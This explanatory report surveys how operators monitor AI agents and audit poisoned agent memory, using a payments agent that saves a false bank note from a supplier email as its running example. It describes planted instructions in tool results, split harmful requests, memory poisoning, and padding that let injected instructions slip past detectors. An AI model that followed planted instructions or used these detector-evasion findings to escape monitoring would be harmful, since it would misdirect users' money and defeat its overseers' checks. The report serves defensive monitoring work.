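For 52.4% of the successful attacks, a general rule fired before the last harmful call, typically one call earlier. For 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call, which is early enough to stop it only if the harness waits for the rule's result before running the tool. The rest raised no alarm. The researchers replayed old records and blocked nothing, so the study doesn't show what an agent would do after being blocked.

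The rules also depend on correctly recognising each type of action. An early version treated some unrelated Slack tools as approvals because it searched tool names for the letters "ack". Fixing this and a similar error raised the detection rate from 61.6% to 70.1%.

### Judging the action while it still matters

A language model can check a record without someone first writing a rule for each danger. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) used about 6,200 artificial transcripts and found that what an operator asks the model to judge makes a large difference. In some transcripts, a user splits a harmful request into parts that each look innocent. In others, a tool result contains a planted instruction, as in AgentDojo.

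They also measured whether each alarm came in time. They defined a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and one at message 71 would be too late.

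The table gives results for three monitors that used the same model, Gemma 4. Results in the last four columns are for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%.

| What the monitor judges | AUROC, split requests | AUROC, planted instructions | Split requests detected | Detected in the window | Planted instructions detected | Detected in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of the whole conversation | 0.960 | 0.521 | 95.6% | 16.6% | Missed the 10% limit | Missed the 10% limit |
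| Latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.952 | 0.985 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Latest action, given only that message | 0.904 | 0.921 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |

Judging intent worked well on split requests but performed close to chance on planted instructions. Judging the agent's latest action worked on both, so it is the safer choice for an operator who doesn't know where harm will come from.

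Most alarms outside the window came early, often in response to preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The monitors also flagged many runs in which the agent was about to refuse. On most models, monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of the runs in which the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have committed to harm.

These timing results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the test data. Choosing thresholds on separate data lowered Gemma's share of timely alarms on split requests by about 12 percentage points on average. A single model also wrote all the agents' replies and simulated the tools.

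For the false bank note, the window runs from Monday, when the agent saves the note, to Friday, when it pays. A monitor that reads one session at a time checks the note and the payment separately. To raise a useful alarm on Monday, it would have to treat saving an unconfirmed account number as harmful in itself.

### Calling an auditor only when a rule fires

Having a model read the record before every action is expensive. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, put a cheap gate in front of the auditor, which works in four steps:

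1. Ordinary code compares the agent's next action with a set of rules. Some look at that action alone, such as a type of shell command. Others look at a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out.
2. If a rule matches, the harness holds the action and calls the auditor. The auditor sees the task, the agent's recent records and a description of the rule.
3. The auditor labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious.
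4. One malicious label or three suspicious ones flag the session. The harness then blocks the action and stops the agent.

The gate starts with one rule, which sends every action that could change state or send information out to the auditor. A language model then studies the missed attacks and false alarms, and proposes new gate rules and audit instructions together. The framework keeps a revision only if it raises

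*J* = *D* − *F* − 0.1 · *C*/*C*₀,

where *D* is the detection rate, *F* the false-alarm rate, and *C*/*C*₀ the token cost relative to the starting version.

After five rounds of tuning, the researchers tested the result on 149 recorded runs, 81 unsafe and 68 safe, from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks. None of these tasks had been used in the tuning.

| Auditing method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
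|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Untuned gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate used less than a third of the tokens that full auditing did and detected most of the same unsafe runs. It missed ten that full auditing detected. In five of them, the gate skipped the important action. In two of those five, the action was a browser click that the log recorded only by number, so no rule could identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five missed runs, the auditor received the relevant actions but rated them too leniently.

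The untuned gate missed far more, although it sent the auditor about four-fifths as many actions as full auditing did. This suggests that its generic audit instructions were probably a large part of the problem. An operator who copies the gate without tuning the instructions could get a poor detector and save only about a fifth of the audits.

The lower false-alarm rate of 5.9% is uncertain because it comes from flagging just 4 safe runs instead of 8. On a separate validation set, the tuned gate flagged 24.2% of safe runs. That set was small, with only 33 safe runs, but an operator should still plan for a false-alarm rate above 5.9%.

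Anthropic's safety filters also raised the detection rate. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the filters sometimes blocked records that contained harmful material. In one case, a request failed because the task asked for screenshots to be taken "silently". Zhang and colleagues counted each blocked record as an alarm, and 14 of the tuned gate's 59 detections depended entirely on these alarms. Without them, the detection rate could have been as low as 55.6%. A note with a wrong account number contains nothing that would trigger the filters, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for the payments company.

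### Ten harmful sessions in 10,000

More than half of the test runs were unsafe, but harmful sessions would be rare at the payments company. Suppose 10 of its 10,000 daily sessions are harmful, and the tuned gate performs as it did in the test. It would catch about 7 of them (10 × 0.728) and raise about 589 false alarms (9,990 × 0.059), so only about one alarm in 82 would be real.

In general, if a share *π* of sessions is harmful, the share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

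*πD* / (*πD* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

| Auditing method | Harmful sessions caught per day | False alarms per day | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 8.2 | 1,179 | 1 in 146 |
| Untuned gate | 3.7 | 1,319 | 1 in 357 |
| Tuned gate | 7.3 | 589 | 1 in 82 |

The tuned gate's false-alarm rate was estimated from only 68 safe runs, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 14%. That would mean roughly 230 to 1,400 false alarms a day, and the company would need to narrow this range before deciding how many people to assign to them.

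The staff who check alarms would cost far more than the auditor. At the Sonnet 5.5 prices used earlier, with all uncached input charged at the standard rate, full auditing costs about 7.3 cents per run and the tuned gate about 2.4 cents, or $725 and $238 a day for 10,000 sessions. If checking an alarm takes $5 of staff time, alarms add $5,900 a day with full auditing and $3,000 with the tuned gate. Reducing false alarms would therefore save the company much more than reducing token use.

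This problem is hard to see in published scores when harmful cases are common in the test. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. None of the eleven varied that share. The paper also tested detectors. One had a respectable AUROC of 0.879 but raised 12 false alarms for every real one when 2% of sessions were attacks. If 0.1% of sessions were attacks, only one in 250 of its alarms would be real.

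Liu and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96 for TraceAegis on a benchmark they built, in which about half of the test cases were abnormal. F1 combines the detection rate with precision. If both were 0.93 for the lower score, the false-alarm rate would be about 7%. At the payments company, a detector with these rates would catch 9 of the 10 harmful sessions, but only one alarm in 76 would be real.

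### Auditing only the high-ranked changes

The company can improve these odds by auditing only sessions where the agent makes a high-ranked change that isn't routine, such as saving bank details or raising an approval limit. The figures in the table hold if 8 of the 10 harmful sessions contain such a change and the tuned gate's two rates still apply.

| Sessions audited per day | Harmful sessions among them | Caught | False alarms | Real alarms |
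|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 7.3 | 589 | 1 in 82 |
| 500 | 8 | 5.8 | 29 | 1 in 6 |
| 100 | 8 | 5.8 | 5 | 1 in 2 |

The auditor is equally accurate in the first and last rows. A larger share of its alarms are real in the last row because 8% of the sessions it examines are harmful, compared with 0.1% in the first. However, the company never examines the two harmful sessions that ranked too low.

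The 5.9% false-alarm rate is the assumption most likely to fail, because honest changes of bank details resemble fraudulent ones much more than routine queries do. When Abbasi and colleagues tested a simple classifier, it flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of harmless sessions chosen to look like attacks. If the auditor's false-alarm rate also tripled, the 100 audited sessions would still produce a manageable number of false alarms, about 16 a day, and one alarm in four would be real.

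The company has only 100 changes of bank details a day, so it could instead phone the supplier to confirm each one, for about $500 a day. A call to a known number is better evidence than a model's assessment of the log, so the auditor should not replace these calls. The auditor is more useful for high-ranked changes that are too frequent or too varied for people to confirm individually.

### Alarms set to the clock

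Some monitors keep a running score instead of judging each action separately. Errors raise the score, which decays over time so that old errors stop counting. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) shows that this can fail when the score decays with clock time, because agents work at very different speeds.

The simplest monitor in the study updates its score *s* after each action:

*s* ← min(1, *s* · 2^(−Δ*t*/150) + 0.15*e*)

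Here Δ*t* is the number of seconds since the last action, and *e* is 1 if the action produced an error and 0 otherwise. The score halves every 150 seconds and triggers an alarm at 0.7.

Suppose an agent acts every 1.5 seconds. Five errors in a row set off the alarm, and a few more push the score to its maximum of 1. The agent must then work for 77 seconds without an error before the score falls below 0.7. That is about 50 actions, more than many sessions contain, so the alarm often stays on for the rest of the session whatever the agent does.

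Now suppose the agent acts once a minute. Even if every action fails, the score approaches

0.15 / (1 − 2^(−60/150)) ≈ 0.62

and never reaches the threshold. With any interval above about 52 seconds, this monitor can't raise an alarm at all.

Modgil replayed 20 recorded coding sessions with different delays between actions. With no delay, the simple monitor's alarm stayed on in all 20 sessions after it first fired. With delays of 60 seconds or more, the alarm never fired. A more complicated monitor failed in much the same way. The median delay was 1.5 seconds in five live runs with a small, fast model. In later work, however, a production agent running on larger models acted more slowly, and its shorter sessions ended before the more complicated monitor's score reached the maximum.

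A safety measure can cause the same failure. If the payments agent waits ten minutes for an employee to approve a payment, the monitor's score loses 94% of its value in the meantime, so errors from just before the wait barely affect it.

Letting the score fade per action instead of per second removes the dependence on speed. Modgil tested a standard method, CUSUM, whose score rises by 1 for an error, falls by 0.1 for every action and never goes below zero. With the alarm set at 1, two errors in a row trigger it at any speed. In the replays, the alarm fired at the same actions whatever the delay.

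CUSUM still repeats its alarm while the score stays high. An operator can prevent this by raising an alarm only when the score first crosses the threshold, and resetting it once the score has fallen well below. That reduced the alarms to at most three per session, but it doesn't fix the missing alarms at slow speeds if the score decays with elapsed time. None of these triggers matched the moments when people thought someone should step in. They would also miss the false bank note, because the call that saved it succeeded.

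### Testing a detector before relying on it

An operator needs to test a detector on tasks that were not in its training data, because a random split can reward memorisation, as Zavrak's comparison of metadata and content showed. New tools need a separate test. Abbasi and colleagues measured tool coverage, the share of calls in a test whose tools also appeared in training. They hid tool names from a neural network that reads sequences of calls:

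| Tool coverage | AUROC | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.936 | 4.5% |
| 0% | 0.674 | 73.7% |

Detectors that relied on tool names had lost their advantage over a simpler detector that ignored names by the time about half the calls used unfamiliar tools. Randomly hiding some names during training largely prevented this. Detectors trained this way kept their false-alarm rate at 7% or below even when every tool was unfamiliar. If the payments company gives its agent a refund tool, it should hide one existing tool from the detector and repeat the test before trusting the old results.

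A detector's success on one benchmark is also weak evidence that it will work elsewhere. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a set of artificial agent sessions, and tested them on AgentDojo. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.52, no better than guessing. One of these methods reached 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo, but five fixed phrases appeared in nearly all the successful attacks there and in none of the harmless runs, so a detector could score well by recognising those phrases.

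Attackers can exploit such shortcuts. In AgentDrift, tool results in attacked sessions tended to be short, and several detectors relied on this. When the researchers added 1,200 characters of padding to each planted instruction, one detector's detection rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3% and another's from 68.2% to zero. They edited only the session records, so the longer instructions might not have worked on a live agent. An operator can run a similar test by changing anything an outsider controls, such as an email's length or wording, and checking whether the detector's score changes.

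Language models not trained on either benchmark transferred much better. They used AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for judging whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. On AgentDojo, Llama 3.3 had an AUROC of 0.930 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had one of 0.934. But if 2% of sessions were attacked, only 9.6% of Llama's alarms would be real. For Sonnet, the figure would be 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift, so even a good general-purpose auditor needs to be tested on the operator's own sessions.

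The company can easily measure the false-alarm rate on its own sessions by running the detector for one ordinary day without letting it block anything. If about 0.1% of sessions are harmful, nearly every alarm is false, and that day's 10,000 sessions are enough to measure a rate near 6% to within about half a percentage point. The company should then compare the number of alarms per day with the number its staff can check. If they can check 40, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.4%, which the company can achieve by setting the threshold so that 40 sessions a day exceed it.

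A threshold chosen this way limits the workload, but the detector may then catch few attacks. Abbasi and colleagues reset one detector's threshold using unlabelled sessions from a new field of work. At an alarm rate suited to 2% of sessions being attacks, the detector caught only 12% to 27% of the attacks. The detection rate therefore has to be measured separately, and real incidents can't be used for this because nobody knows how many the detector missed.

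The company can use drills instead. It could invent a supplier, send the agent an email announcing a new bank account that the company itself owns, and check whether the detector flags the resulting note. In a later session, the agent could pay a dollar to that account to test the second stage. The wording and amounts have to vary and look ordinary, or the detector may learn to recognise drills. If it flags 22 of 30, the true detection rate for that type of change is probably between 56% and 86%. Deletions and leaks need separate drills, because results for bank details don't show how well the detector catches them. After each drill, the company has to remove the false note from the agent's memory and anything later sessions have derived from it.

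## Auditing and repairing what an agent has stored

Cleaning up after a drill is easy because the company knows which false note it planted. Outside a drill, someone first has to find the false note among everything the agent has saved, and the note may not have done any harm yet.

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes an example similar to the wrong bank account case. On 30 May, an agent reads a supplier's document with payment instructions that expire on 30 June, and saves them without the expiry date. On 13 July, it uses them to pay an invoice, and the money goes to an obsolete account. A reviewer who read every session from the first week of July would find nothing wrong, because the agent had saved the note in May and hadn't used it yet. But the note was in memory for all 44 days, so anyone who checked the memory could have found it.

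### Comparing the memory with an approved copy

An audit of stored state compares a snapshot, which is a complete copy of that state, with an earlier snapshot that someone has approved. The payments company could do it in eight steps:

1. Copy everything that earlier sessions can pass on to later ones. Besides notes, this includes instruction files, permissions, saved credentials, scheduled jobs and the memory's search index.
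2. Compare the copy with the last approved snapshot, and list every addition, edit and deletion.
3. Look up the source and authority label of each new or edited entry in the transfer records.
4. Test the entries that could justify a consequential action by running a trial task with and without each one.
5. Quarantine doubtful entries, which means keeping them for investigation but hiding them from the agent.
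6. Trace which other entries and actions came from the bad ones.
7. Correct or delete the bad entries and whatever depends on them, then replay the affected tasks in a fresh session.
8. Approve the repaired snapshot as the new baseline.

The list should include deletions because a missing note can be as dangerous as a false one. If the agent erases "always phone this supplier before changing its account", a reviewer who reads only the remaining entries won't notice the loss.

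Suppose the agent adds or edits 1,000 notes a day, including the 100 with bank details. Ordinary code can list them without a model. For the trial in step 4, the harness gives the agent a sample invoice and a dummy payment tool, once with the note and once without it. If the payment destination changes, the note affects where the agent sends money. At ten cents a session, testing 100 notes would cost $20 a day. The trial doesn't show whether a note is true, so it adds little for notes that contain an account number. It is more useful for notes that refer to bank details without containing any digits.

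Gao and colleagues corrected most answers by removing planted records from the retrieved notes. They got similar results when they deleted the planted record from the store and searched again. But they knew which record to delete, which an auditor usually doesn't.

Knowing where each entry came from helps an auditor find the harmful ones. *memorywire* (2026), a proposal for a common format for memory operations, compares seven ways of cleaning a poisoned memory on its developers' own benchmark. Deleting entries from untrusted sources worked best. When an entry from a trusted source mixed a harmful instruction with sound information, no automatic method could remove the instruction without also destroying the sound information, so the developers' recovery tool quarantines such entries for a person to review. For the payments company, deleting by source would remove too much, since much of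 what the agent knows about suppliers comes from their emails. The company can instead use the source to decide which notes to check first.

Comparing snapshots gives the company only one chance to catch each false entry. If the auditor misses it, the entry becomes part of the approved baseline and never appears on the list again. The company should therefore recheck all high-ranked entries from time to time, including old ones. The first audit has no approved snapshot to compare with, so it has to cover the whole store.

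### Daily or weekly

Suppose the false note is a general one, such as "new bank details need no confirmation", and *r* = 40 sessions a day read it. If it enters memory at a random time and the company audits every *T* days, the note waits *T*/2 days on average before an audit. The average number of exposed sessions is

*rT*/2,

which is 140 for a weekly audit and 20 for a daily one. The worst cases are twice as high. These figures assume that the first audit finds the note.

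Auditing more often doesn't greatly increase the number of entries to check, because seven daily lists contain about as many changes as one weekly list. The additional cost is mainly the fixed work of each audit, such as running the comparison and approving the new snapshot. Let this cost *F* = $100, and suppose a note like this appears once every ten days, so *b* = 0.1 a day. If each exposed session loses *L* dollars on average, the daily cost of audits and losses together is

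*F*/*T* + *brLT*/2.

An average loss of $10 would mean that one exposed session in 4,000 sends $40,000 to the wrong account.

| Audit interval | Sessions exposed per note | Daily cost if *L* = $10 | Daily cost if *L* = $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 | $120 | $300 |
| 2 days | 40 | $90 | $450 |
| 7 days | 140 | $154 | $1,414 |

The cheapest interval is √(2*F*/(*brL*)), or about 2.2 days in the third column and 17 hours in the last. Because of the square root, estimating the loss at four times its true value only halves the interval, so the company can use rough figures to choose a sensible interval.

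Notes about a single supplier differ because the agent may not read one until days after saving it. An audit at any time between Monday's false note and Friday's payment could have prevented the loss. A daily audit would always fall within those four days, and a weekly audit would have a four in seven chance of doing so. For the note that went unused for 44 days, even a monthly audit would have been early enough.

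### Working back from a harmful act

Once the agent has done something harmful, an auditor can start from that act and look for the entries behind it. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, automate this search. Their method needs the task that went wrong, the agent's output, and a way to rerun the agent, and it works as follows:

1. It collects the harmful events, together with the entries that the agent retrieved in each.
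2. It removes one retrieved entry, searches the memory again and reruns the task. The entry's influence is *h*(*y*) − *h*(*y*′), where *y* is the original output, *y*′ is the new one, and *h* is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. An entry scores 1 if the harm disappears without it. The method repeats this for every retrieved entry and adds up the scores over all events.
3. It links entries with similar meanings across the whole memory, and a small language model checks linked entries for contradictions. An entry's oddness is the sum, over its neighbours, of the strength of the contradiction multiplied by the similarity.
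4. It puts both scores on the same scale and ranks the entries by 0.6 × influence + 0.4 × oddness.
5. It removes the highest-ranked entries together, after analysing every event, so that an early deletion can't distort later results.

Tan and colleagues tested this against MINJA, which poisons memory through ordinary questions. One agent answered multiple-choice questions, and the planted entries made it give a wrong letter whenever a question mentioned food. Another agent shopped online, and the planted entries made it steer people who wanted a toothbrush to a product the attacker had chosen. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

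| Test | Before the audit | Random deletion | Influence only | Oddness only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70% | 74% | 32% | 46% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70% | 70% | 28% | 49% | 10% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 87.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0% |

The two scores clearly work better together, but the 0% results depend on the weight of 0.6. On the GPT-4o questions, a weight of 0.4 left 34% of attacks working and a weight of 0.8 left 29%. An operator wouldn't know the best weight for its own memory. The paper also reports inconsistent results for DeepSeek with the same share of planted entries, giving a result of 10% in one place and 0% in another.

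The method stops working when planted entries are common. In the question test, it removed the threat when up to 20% of the memory was planted, but at 25% the attack on GPT-4o still succeeded 60% of the time. In the shopping test, the method worked at 15% and did nothing useful at 24%. When there are this many planted entries, they support one another, so removing one changes nothing, and they no longer contradict neighbouring entries. At that point, Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of the memory.

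Even two entries can cause this problem if they concern the same supplier. After Friday's payment, the payments agent had Monday's false note and its own note that seemed to confirm the account. If either one were removed, the agent would still use the other for the next payment, so both would get an influence score of zero, even if the memory held many sound notes about other suppliers. The company can avoid this by using its transfer records to find all the notes that trace back to the same email and removing them together.

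MemAudit can't start until someone has noticed the harm, which might take several weeks in the payments case. It also needs a log of what the agent retrieved, or a way to reconstruct it. It is cheap to run because it needs only one consumer graphics card and the reruns. For a payment that drew on five notes, the reruns would cost about 50 cents if the harness replaces the real payment tool with a dummy.

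The method did much worse in a test by another group. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested an adapted version on 150 failed tasks in shopping, travel and customer support. Even with help from the test's answer key, it removed only 31.1% of the faulty entries, which included outdated notes and notes about the wrong user as well as planted ones. The researchers were comparing it with their own method, but the result still suggests that the success against MINJA doesn't carry over to ordinary errors.

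### Repairing what depends on a bad entry

Wang and colleagues' method begins once someone has identified the faulty entries. It uses the agent's records to trace every claim, plan, action and memory that depended on them, and keeps any that also have independent support. It then deletes the faulty entries, quarantines unsupported memories that repeat their content, and reruns only the steps that affect the final answer. The researchers also loaded each repaired memory into a fresh session and repeated the request to see whether the failure came back.

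| Repair | Failed task corrected | Failure came back, among corrected tasks | Sound memories kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete everything the task retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Let a model judge what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Trace dependencies, rerun affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
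| Trace dependencies, rerun nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

More than a quarter of the tasks corrected by the selective method later failed again, mostly because of outdated notes, so a correct answer straight after a repair is weak evidence that the memory is sound. Rerunning nearly everything reduced the repeat failures to 7.1%. At the payments agent's prices, this fuller rerun would cost about 21 cents instead of 5, so the company should use it for any note that can direct a payment.

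The check for independent support is too lenient for payments because it keeps a plan if one unaffected source supports any part of it. In Friday's plan to pay $40,000, the account number came from the false note and the amount came from a genuine invoice. The invoice would count as independent support, so the agent's later note about the payment could stay in memory with the wrong account number. A safer rule would require an independent source for the account number itself. The test provides little evidence of how well the method cleans up derived memories, because 141 of the 143 candidates kept their support and the method quarantined none.

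Tracing can also mark too many memories for deletion. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) treats a derived memory as dependent on everything its writer could see. Under that cautious rule, removing one conversational turn erased 58.2 derived memories on average. The number erased depends on how much text the writer sees at once. In Lin and colleagues' tests on ten conversations, forgetting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of derived memories when the writer summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it worked on four turns at a time. The agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 in the first case and barely changed in the second. The payments company can make later repairs less destructive by having its nightly job merge notes about one supplier at a time.

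### What a repair leaves behind

Deleting a bad entry often leaves its effects in summaries, merged notes and learned procedures. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* makes this point about user profiles, where a claim may stay active after the conversation it came from is gone.

*SkillJack* (2026) tested agents that turn records of past tasks into reusable procedures, called skills. Skills learned from poisoned records led to policy violations in 10 of 25 tasks, and violations still occurred in 8 after the researchers deleted the records. The test was small, but the mechanism is simple. Once an agent has a skill, it no longer needs the record. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that a repair has to follow the chain of derivation, not just clean one storage location. Even that may not be enough. In another study that Lin and colleagues describe, removing harmful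 skills recovered little of an agent's lost performance, and removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

Actions outside the agent's own systems have to be repaired separately. Ding and colleagues distinguish restoring an agent's internal state, restoring a workflow, and reversing effects in the outside world, and found that rollback was the least developed capability in the research they surveyed. To repair the effects of the false note, staff have to list every payment that relied on it, ask the bank to recall the money, and tell the supplier. They also have to block replayed tasks from using the real payment tool, or a replay could pay the invoice a second time.

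The least visible remnant is the KV cache, where the server running the model stores its computations on earlier text. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested what happens when an application deletes part of a conversation but keeps the cache. Their agents had to send a sensitive file to an approved recipient. Before they sent it, the application deleted an abandoned part of the conversation that named a different recipient.

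The attacker's address was missing from the final request in all 63 cases, but the agent still sent the file there in 25 of them. The researchers reran each case with the same request and a rebuilt cache, and no file went to the wrong address, which is strong evidence that the cache caused the failures. Of the seven open models, two failed in all nine of their cases and three failed in none. The rollback feature of LangGraph, an agent framework, didn't help, and 25 of 45 cases still failed. Telling the model to distrust rejected content reduced failures only to 14 of 45.

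Clearing the affected session's cache, or cutting the cache back to the last valid point, fixes the problem. The risk applies to applications that keep a session's cache and continue from it, but not to common servers that reuse a cache only when its text matches the new request. Zhang and Yang didn't test commercial providers' hidden caches, so the risk there is unknown. Shah and Kathrotia suggest recording which cache belongs to each restored session. If a provider hides this information, the harness can resend the full prompt with a changed opening so that it doesn't match the old cache. The payments company should also close any session that read the false note before the repair.

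### Deleting sound entries by mistake

In the MemSecBench tests, agents repairing their memory lost sound memories more often than they left bad content in place. Chen and colleagues ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. After a successful attack, they asked the agent in neutral terms to repair its memory, without identifying the bad entry. On average, the agents removed the bad content in 86.3% of poisoned cases but kept all the required sound memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%.

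Losing a single required memory counted as a failure, so 62.5% doesn't mean that agents deleted more than a third of their memories. Results also varied greatly between set-ups. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, agents succeeded at both in 93.3% of cases on the OpenClaw harness and 24.0% on Hermes. An operator therefore can't judge a repair method from results on another harness.

An audit is most likely to remove a correct entry when that entry is unusual. When a supplier really changes banks, the new note contradicts every older one, as a false note would. Tan and colleagues mention flagging entries whose oddness score is more than two standard deviations above average. If the scores followed a normal curve, this would flag about 2.3% of entries even in a memory with no false entries, or 2,300 notes out of 100,000.

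Quarantine makes such mistakes easier to reverse, but hiding a correct note can also cause harm. If the agent can't see that a supplier has changed its bank account, it may pay the old one. The harness should therefore hold payments to a supplier while any note about its bank details is in quarantine. An employee can then phone the supplier to find out whether the note is correct, since neither score can establish that.

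### Who reads the notes and who keeps the approved copy

An audit exposes private information to people who wouldn't otherwise see it. Lin and colleagues propose letting operators hide parts of an entry's history from less privileged readers. At the payments company, most auditors need only the type of change, its source, and whether the account number matches the supplier record. Only the employee who phones the supplier needs to see the number. If a model does the checking, the company also has to decide whether the model's provider may receive these notes.

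The agent must not be able to edit the approved snapshot. If a false note gets into it, comparisons won't flag the note and every restore will bring it back. The people who run the agent shouldn't control the snapshot alone either, because they could rewrite it. The company's finance controller could keep the snapshots in write-once storage and require a second person to approve each new one.

Snapshots are worth keeping for longer than a bad note is likely to go unnoticed. A company that kept only 30 days of snapshots would have had no clean copy when the note from 30 May misdirected a payment on 13 July. Restoring an old snapshot can bring back erased personal data, so Lin and colleagues would apply current deletions and access rules to any restored state. The company therefore needs to keep a list of erasure requests outside the snapshots and apply it before the agent can read the restored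 memory.
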